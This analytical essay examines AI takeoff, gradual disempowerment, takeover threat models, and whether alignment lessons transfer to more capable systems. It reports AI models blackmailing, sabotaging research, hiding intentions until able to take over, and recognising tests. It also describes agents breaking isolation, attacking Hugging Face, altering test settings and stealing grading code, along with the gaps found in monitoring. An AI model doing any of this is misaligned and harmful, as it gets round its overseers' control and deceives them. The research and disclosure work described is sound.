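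Competition might also continue after a settlement. Secure borders would prevent conquest, but people could still move, trade and copy their neighbours. Bostrom points out that in a divided world, a badly run state can lose people to its rivals or learn from their success. Rulers who controlled what their citizens believed could shut out much of this influence, but not every ruler would want to.

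Rivals could also agree to a settlement that expires. Forethought recommends that a coalition building AGI adopt explicitly interim rules, with a binding promise to renegotiate them after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. People would then design the lasting arrangement after more thought and with the help of better AI. *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month once a panel of experts confirms that AI has crossed an agreed threshold, and hold an international convention during the pause.

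The obvious danger of interim rules is lock-in escape velocity, where whoever runs the temporary arrangement can use the time to make it permanent. But AI that could enforce a treaty forever could presumably also enforce an expiry date. Much would depend on whether the negotiators included one before any rival pulled ahead.

### One settlement or several

Rivals need not settle everything at once. A country could use AI to make its own constitution permanent. This would decide the world's whole future only if that country later dominated the others, and would decide part of it if the country kept its share of power. The great powers could permanently ban engineered pandemics without deciding who governs anything. An agreement to divide the resources of space is more likely to be decisive by itself, because those resources are far greater than Earth's.

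Separate settlements limit the damage from any one mistake, and people can learn from earlier settlements. Bostrom warns that if a single world order (a "singleton") goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

But a series of modest agreements can also add up to a final settlement that nobody negotiated. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if stability increased gradually, there might be no sharp point at which values became locked in. Control over resources could become fixed in the same way. For example, the great powers might first agree to respect one another's borders, then give each country a quota of rocket launches to keep orbits safe, and later let everyone keep whatever they reach in space. The quotas would then largely determine who owned the solar system, even though the officials who negotiated them might have seen them only as a safety measure.

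## Loss of control with no identifiable decisive moment

People could lose control of the future through millions of ordinary decisions about whom to hire, what to buy and whose advice to take, without a treaty, battle or coup to mark the loss. Christiano described a version of this in 2019, alongside his scenario of correlated failure. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe if they can't measure what they care about.

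### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of such a process. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need for people matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

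In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Somebody who wants coffee can buy it because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. No firm has to intend this, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so AI replaces them sooner.

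Wages might not give much warning of a gradual loss of control, and could even be reassuring early on. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero, and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, known as *rentier states*, can be less responsive to those citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. If AI also did the policing, the government would no longer depend on officers' obedience.

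The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because it was easy for models to reproduce.

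Living standards might rise even as people make a shrinking share of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

### How losses spread

When one institution corrects harm that AI causes elsewhere in society, people become more dependent on that institution. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so they lose one source of influence over the government while coming to depend on it for income. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains influence over what they read.

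Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A country that refused to go along might grow more slowly than its rivals, so the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least say.

People could lose control this way even if AI systems never sought power or acted together, and each did what its user asked. This is the main difference from a critical try, where safety depends on whether AI systems choose to rebel.

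Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research question what tipping points exist beyond which people's influence is critically weakened. They don't show that the process has no threshold, so it may still have a decisive juncture that nobody has found.

### Accumulated damage and a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes human extinction or an irrecoverable decline. Accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse.

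Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has poisoned public debate, household devices give hackers a way into critical systems, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

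The accumulative path still includes a dramatic event, the blackout, but it is decisive only because of the damage that came before it. A sturdier society might have survived the same attack. If this attack had failed, another shock could have had the same effect a year later, so preventing one trigger would give society more time but wouldn't repair the earlier damage.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible.

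Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list accumulative collapse and gradual takeover by aligned AI as separate risks from a takeover by misaligned AI. They argue that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They also point out that such risks could arise at many stages, including long after the first AGI. Getting safely past one dangerous moment would not rule them out.

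### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out people organising, striking or changing their minds. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's picture of technology as opening a door that people can still decline to walk through.

Jedlička's criticism isn't quite fair. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens do resist surveillance, but their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help a state stop protests before they start. Still, Jedlička is right that neither account takes seriously the chance that resistance succeeds.

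His own proposal, however, is a *social singularity*, a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that superhuman AI is coming. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts are sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to take their work or their vote might revolt, ban AI or start a war while it was still improving smoothly. A gradual loss of influence could therefore provoke a sharp juncture with an uncertain outcome.

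### Whether AI advisers would stop the drift

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that everybody could lose power this way if developers solve alignment. A few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. They would have truthful, superhuman AI assistants to warn them that their current course would end in disaster, and very strong reasons to listen. Because the problem would develop slowly, they could also respond as it emerged, with better information than anyone has today.

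He also disputes the economics. If people earn no wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. Even if AI systems could earn wages, the ease of making more copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He expects a few owners and officials to keep their power while most people lose theirs. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

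Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence. But the entrepreneurs could own what they built, so the example counts against Davidson mainly if AI systems can own things too.

Others have argued over a simpler case, in which two groups of people compete, each with its own AI. One group asks its AI for as much power as possible, and the other asks for the same on condition that people stay in charge. A defender of gradual disempowerment expects the first group to win and its people to lose control. A critic replies that a truly aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gains.

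The outcome depends largely on whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or every year. Suppose a cautious group and its rival start with equal resources. If the cautious group loses 10% once, it keeps about 47% of their combined resources permanently. If the rival instead grows 10% a year relative to the cautious group, the cautious group's share falls to 13% after 20 years and to under 1% after 50. That share never falls by more than 2.4 percentage points in a single year, so no year stands out as decisive.

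Truthful advisers would help people notice a gradual loss of control, if people wanted to know. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an analysis of podcast interviews, reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal assistants to block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He assumes that each person's assistant will be at least as clever as the AI trying to persuade them. The assistant would also have to work for that person rather than for the company that sells it.

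Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies and several rival blocs develop frontier AI. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply them. Truthful assistants may remain on sale, but most people treat their warnings as attacks by political opponents. Governments want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Countries that see the danger can't verify one another's AI, because none will let another's unverified system inspect its secrets.

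He still considers this unlikely, for several reasons. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies would also want honest advice for themselves. AI good enough to cause the problem could also do a lot of research on fixing its own remaining flaws, so a long period of slightly misaligned AI may not be stable.

The reply about advisers is a strong objection to the claim that every human will lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who aren't leaders. A few dozen well-advised leaders could keep control of AI without restoring any of the bargaining power that workers, taxpayers and soldiers had lost.

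### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that there will be a decisive moment, but for a different reason. In *AGI is not a milestone*, on their AI Snake Oil blog, they argue that AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI systems or their effects. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on. If AGI were such an important milestone, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it? As the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view, AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion, not sudden breakthroughs.

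In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the development and adoption of AI into stages. Invention produces a method, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users then try the product, and habits and organisations adapt later. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

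Adoption figures from 2026 give this view mixed support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people said in May 2026 that they used generative AI. That is fast adoption even compared with smartphones, since ChatGPT had come out only three and a half years earlier. But only a quarter of users, or about 15% of everyone, said they used it every day. Surveys of use at work conflict, with one finding a decrease and others finding continued growth towards 50%.

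The evidence on capabilities is similarly mixed. AI can now help prove an old conjecture, yet the best public models still fell short as employees in Epoch AI's trial. This is roughly the gap Narayanan describes between models and useful products.

His argument is weakest for work that AI companies do themselves. A company can use its own new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers to reorganise. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is already happening. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a fast intelligence explosion inside an AI company, or stop the company from using hacking tools it had never sold.

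Today's adoption rates are also a poor guide to AI that could speed up its own adoption, as Sarma and colleagues pointed out. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander doesn't estimate how long adoption would take in the slowest quarter of cases, because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to drawing much from any single result, including one impressive proof. On their site AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with one model, GPT-5, had moved people towards their view.

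Gradual disempowerment is a theory about what happens as organisations adopt AI, so slow adoption also doesn't count against it. The delay gives people longer to respond, but they can't tell from surveys of how many people use AI whether they need to. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

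### The last moment at which people could turn back

A quick answer to all these accounts is that there is always one decisive juncture. If people lose control for good, then at one time they could have prevented it and at a later time they could not, so there must have been a last moment when they still could. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, comes close to making this true by definition when he writes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history".

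A gradual AI takeoff may include a moment after which loss of control is unavoidable, but knowing this is not very informative if no one can identify the moment. Similarly, a lifelong smoker may have smoked one particular cigarette that made cancer unavoidable, but doctors don't base their advice on that cigarette because no one could recognize it in time to refuse it.

The timing of the supposed decisive moment also depends on how small a chance of keeping control counts as too late. Suppose people have an 80% chance of keeping control if they begin a serious effort now, and that this chance halves with every five years of delay. It falls below 50% after about three years, below 10% after 15 and below 1% after 32, so different thresholds could put the last moment almost anywhere in three decades.

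The point of no return also depends on who is acting. One of Kokotajlo's critics compared it to the point at which a falling ball is moving too fast for a net to catch, which depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had always meant the point at which a particular group loses most of the influence it has now. A government could still have options years after a group of safety researchers had run out of them.

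A last moment is useful for planning only if it meets three conditions. It has to be short, or "the decisive juncture" is just a name for the whole period. People have to be able to recognise it at the time, or they can't hold money, allies and political support in reserve for it. And somebody has to be able to change the outcome by acting during it.

| Process | Short? | Recognisable at the time? | Open to deliberate action? |
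|---|---|---|---|
| Military takeover: the attack itself | Yes | Usually, unless it is covert | Yes for the attacker, barely for the victim |
| Military takeover: the last chance to prevent it | Perhaps months or years | Poorly | Yes, by sabotage, war or agreement |
| An economic lead that compounds | Possibly, if growth is very fast | Poorly, unless a government acts openly | Yes, while the lead is small |
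| A slow loss of influence | No | No | Yes, but each action does little |

A military takeover comes closest to the usual picture of an AI takeover, but its victims lose their chance to prevent it before the attack. In 2020 Kokotajlo imagined a superhuman AI that its developers still keep contained. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. AI may take years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled. People could have changed the situation a little earlier, when the danger was harder to see and each year of AI progress looked much like the one before. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* records that Kokotajlo later came to think less about decisive strategic advantages and more about points of no return.

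The decisive moment is hardest to recognise in time when the lead is economic and compounding. As in the RAND model, such a lead can start to reinforce itself well before the gap looks alarming. A public decision could make the moment much easier to recognise. For example, if the leading country announced that it would stop selling its best AI abroad, its rivals would know that they had to respond. They would have no such signal if the lead grew through thousands of separate investments.

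A slow loss of influence fails the tests of length and recognition, and because it passes the test of action in almost every year, no year stands out. Another of Kokotajlo's examples shows why Davidson's advice to respond as problems emerge might fail. Weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy and start to drive a takeoff, and everyone can see that safety research is falling behind. By then, so many people are making money from AI that they have the political power to block any attempt to slow it down. Kokotajlo allows that a gradual loss of control might already have begun.

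Some decisions within such a process could still pass all three tests. A legislature might vote on whether AI systems can own property. Kulveit and colleagues would restrict such ownership, and Davidson would want a human to own any company that AI runs, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. The vote would take a day, everyone would know about it, and the legislators could vote either way. It would be a juncture, but not a decisive one as long as a later legislature could reverse it. If AI-run companies then became rich enough to block any repeal, the vote might turn out to have mattered more than any other, though the legislators would have had little way of knowing that at the time.

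## Whether lessons from early failures carry over to the decisive one

One advantage of a gradual takeoff is that AI systems too weak to do lasting harm will go wrong in small ways, and developers can fix the causes before stronger systems arrive. But this helps only if lessons from systems that can't take control still hold for systems that can.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat this as the central difficulty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. Developers have to align AI Before, and the alignment has to keep working After, from the first critical try onwards.

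*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the job. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

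A developer could try to simulate the decisive situation by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to work well, because an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really seize power. An AI that has only been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. A good enough theory of how AI systems think might let researchers predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity. But nobody could check that prediction until the opportunity was real, and by then AI systems might have designed successors that worked differently inside. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because people would get only one chance to find out whether it worked.

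Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers who understand a new system thoroughly sometimes get it right the first time, as with some space probes, but they think nobody understands AI nearly that well. As a warning, they cite Newtonian mechanics, which made accurate predictions for centuries but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only signs of this flaw were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator who banned the flight on that evidence would have looked absurd.

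The example is good but selective. Newton's laws carried over very well from falling objects on Earth to moons and comets, which nobody could experiment on. So a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions but often doesn't, and the example doesn't help us judge which will happen with AI.

### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Collier objected that the one-try argument depends on the unstated premise that studying today's AI can teach nobody anything because superintelligence will be so different. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thought people would have more than one shot. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

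The alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the number of tries does not depend on how much people know beforehand. He imagined an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it, even though space agencies already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft. Harms agreed that a long, slow period with weaker AI would help, and compared it to fighting easy monsters before the boss in a role-playing game. If a weak AI tried to take over and failed, researchers might learn something useful, but they still would not have worked with an AI strong enough to succeed.

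*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes an earlier remark in which Christiano separated the two claims. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures before then.

Carlsmith takes much the same position in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. People can learn from any failure that doesn't end in extinction, including an AI's unsuccessful attempt to take over. They also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice may not be possible, for instance because the systems might work against attempts to learn their motives.

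He adds that if people want a particular disaster never to happen, they must avoid it on the second and third tries too. This standard is higher than the phrase "first critical try" suggests. If each new generation of AI after the crossing had an independent 1% chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one of fifty generations would try would be about 39%.

In the comments on Harms's post, Clara Collier said she thinks only that people *might* be fine because progress will be gradual. She objected that the book claims certain doom without ruling this out. She also denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, since success depends on what the AI is up against. Some steps, such as manufacturing a biological weapon, may need slow experiments however clever the AI is. There could be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts and still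 can't defeat humanity.

By this stage the two sides were partly arguing about the meaning of "try". Gradual progress lets people test a method on capable AI many times, but they could not try again after a failure that killed everyone. Collier's wide range would give people longer to practise before the decisive juncture, but they would still have to get through it.

### A succession of Bobs

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks the line between Before and After is too sharp. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he argues that different skills will pass human level at different times, and that people defending themselves will have better AI too. He also expects more accidents as AI spreads, well before any system could kill everyone.

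Barak therefore rewrites the story of Bob to include many Bobs, one after another, doing work with real consequences. An early one works as an intern. Later ones manage teams of other Bobs, then one becomes mayor of a town, and another runs a province. For disaster to arrive without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak finds that very unlikely. If things end badly, he expects that people will have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

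A commenter answered that the gap is between failures people can observe and failures that kill the observer. A method still has to work on both sides of that gap, even if the move from one to the other is smooth. Barak accepts that, once AI is deeply integrated into infrastructure, the harm could extend to human extinction if all the systems turned malicious at once. So he seems to accept that there will be an After, but he expects the last systems before it to be very similar to the first ones in it.

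His prediction of steadily growing failures also depends on how safety work affects failures. It might make them rarer without making the worst ones less severe. Suppose a system used to fail once in a thousand tasks and now fails once in a million, but some of its tasks now involve commanding an army. Its record would look better every year until it failed at one of those tasks.

### The last safe case and the first dangerous one

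Most of the dispute is about how closely the most capable AI that can't take over resembles the least capable AI that can. If they differ only slightly, methods that work on the first will probably work on the second. But two systems with nearly the same abilities could still behave very differently.

*ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of chess computers, which it says improved by about 50 Elo points a year. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later could expect to lose 90%. (By the Elo formula, that reversal takes about 760 points, which would take about 15 years at that rate rather than ten.) The post also points to programming, where AI went from somewhat useful to transforming the work in only nine months in 2025.

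If AI's ability to outwit humanity grew ten times as fast as its ability at chess did, its chance of winning would rise from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. Several generations of models might be released in that time. Midway through, an AI that tried to take over would fail about half the time, and people could learn a great deal from an attempt they survived. An AI might try despite poor odds if it expected a rival with different goals to replace it soon.

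An AI that expected its odds to improve would have a reason to wait. The chess comparison leaves this out, since a chess computer doesn't lose on purpose while it is too weak to win the championship.

The post also discusses the hope that dangerous skills might arrive one at a time, letting people study each in isolation. But the early skills would keep improving in the meantime. If skill at automated research came last, for example, AI might already be extremely persuasive by then.

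Another commenter on Barak's post described how AI systems could defeat most attempts to learn from early failures by waiting to act. In this scenario, systems above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide bad intentions, but they can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study bad intentions only in systems below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also be misleading examples, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding.

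Barak notes that the length of task AI can complete has been roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, if tasks at level Y are 64 times as long as those at level X, AI would take three years to get from X to Y, and a clean record during those years would mean very little.

A clean test result is weak evidence of alignment if the tests would miss most badly aligned models. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that their alignment methods work, and that a well-aligned model has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm. A clean result would raise their confidence to 83% if the tests catch badly aligned models 80% of the time, but only to 51% if they catch them 10% of the time.

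The commenter called this case relatively pessimistic, and it depends on AI systems caring whether later models succeed. Barak doubts that a model would both want only to take over the world and identify so closely with its successors that it would leave the takeover to them. He agrees that scheming is among the harder things to study, but thinks researchers can learn from current models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse. Harms thinks it is hard to predict whether the first dangerous AI will be much like current ones.

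Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' minds. One commenter wanted to see a failure rate near zero on tasks that models can already do. For example, models should never delete a whole codebase by mistake or lie in their written reasoning. This seems reasonable. Such a low failure rate wouldn't prove that the methods work After, but it is hard to trust a method After if it doesn't fully work Before.

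### What partial transfer would do

An illustrative example shows how much depends on the fraction of each lesson that carries over. Suppose the final failure has a 30% chance of happening if people learn nothing beforehand. They then learn four lessons from earlier failures, each of which would halve the risk if it carried over completely. If only a fraction t of each lesson's benefit carries over, the remaining risk is

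R = 30% × (1 − t/2)⁴

| Share of each lesson's benefit that transfers | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1.9% |
| Three quarters | 4.6% |
| Half | 9.5% |
| A quarter | 17.6% |
| None | 30% |

With full transfer, the four lessons reduce the risk to about 2%. If only a quarter of the benefit transfers, the risk is still about 18%, and reducing it to 2% would take 21 lessons of the same quality in total. Developers who assumed full transfer in that case would underestimate their risk by a factor of about nine.

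The result is worse if the lessons all depend on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the assumption holds and all four lessons transfer fully, and a 75% chance that it fails and none do. The average transfer is still a quarter, but the remaining risk is 23%. More lessons that depend on the same assumption could not bring it below 22.5%.

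### When a system recognises a test

A system might behave differently once the stakes are real, but only if it can tell a test from reality. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about studying what happens inside models, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

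Tests might also exaggerate how badly a model would behave in an ordinary job. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AI tends to act in science fiction. Whether a test makes a model look better or worse, researchers are partly measuring how the model interprets the scene.

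One way to find out whether a model has recognised a test is to read the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model could therefore recognise a test without leaving a written trace. Lindsey's team is putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activity directly. Yudkowsky and Soares would still question whether a method for reading today's models will work on their successors.

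### Removing the symptom

A fix can also stop the failure that prompted it but leave the cause in place. The clearest measurements come from Kutasov and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Earlier research had found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 had finished its basic training before those findings came out, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of the tests.

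| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

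(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Examples that explained the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour.

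Training directly on scenarios like the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

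Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits lasted through later training.

These results are good evidence that lessons can carry over from one setting to a very different one. They are much weaker evidence about After, because no model in the experiments could have carried out a takeover. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and don't yet know whether the methods will keep working as models improve.

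Newer evidence also suggests that such success is not typical. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May results, which came from the methods that worked best after a lot of searching.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations that probed for misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

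A factor of 4.7 is a fairly small step, though. Applying the same fix to a model 100 times as large would take about three such steps. If each step kept 90% of the benefit, 73% would remain, and if each kept half, an eighth would remain. Researchers also already know how to measure the ten failures, but they might not have anticipated a failure that first appeared After.

Someone can therefore be pleased with current AI and still worry that its lessons won't carry over to future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

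### When lessons go out of date

The blackmail problem arose partly because most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough while people mainly chatted with models, but was no longer enough once models began to act as agents. Yudkowsky and Soares give an older example in their book. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users found the refusals had not fully carried over to Portuguese.

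Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, its first model with the new training, in November, so a decent repair came about six months after the problem. If AI progress sped up tenfold and repairs still took six months, models would advance by five years' worth of today's progress before each repair was ready. Kokotajlo uses the same arithmetic to argue that a short lead is valuable, but here the people trying to make AI safe are falling behind.

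AI might speed up the repairs too. The agents that Chen and colleagues used needed about half an hour of training for each method they tried, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents had a benchmark to measure whether a method had worked. When people have to judge the answers, their judging may not get ten times faster, and the problems that require it are probably the ones that matter most for AI that is good at hiding things.

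### When developers keep failures private

A lesson can also fail to reach the company that needs it. If several companies are close together in capability, the first dangerous AI may come from a company that never saw the relevant failure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even when a company publishes its methods, others may find that undocumented details matter.

Companies disclose some failures. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. OpenAI announced in November that four outside organisations would assess its work from inside and publish independently, although it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies have commercial secrets to protect, and a full account of how a failure arose may reveal how they trained the model.

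### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated the following month, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on its own research computers, where they changed test settings and obtained private grading code.

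OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and it is close to what Barak predicted. The failure was large and involved real systems, but people could recover from it and study it.

But these agents went after something immediately useful to them and left plenty of evidence, rather than scheming patiently. A company could fix everything that went wrong in July and still not know what a more capable system would do if it had a reason to wait.

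In response, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In September, about two months after the first containment failure, the company had another, much smaller one, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

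OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes since then. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, 1,200 agents each taking one action a second would take 42,000 actions. OpenAI also requires written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

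Two outside researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, began checking OpenAI's monitoring two days after the five agents got into its research computers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three weeks they spent inside the company, where they could see its code and the monitor's instructions and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the company monitored, and whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring.

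METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal agent monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the monitoring system covered roughly 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic. If the gaps fell at random, about 70 to 300 agents in a swarm of 1,200 would have gone unwatched. When the exercise began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, where a model picks up many of its habits. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), one weakness could in principle have let a coding agent take any action available to the person running it.

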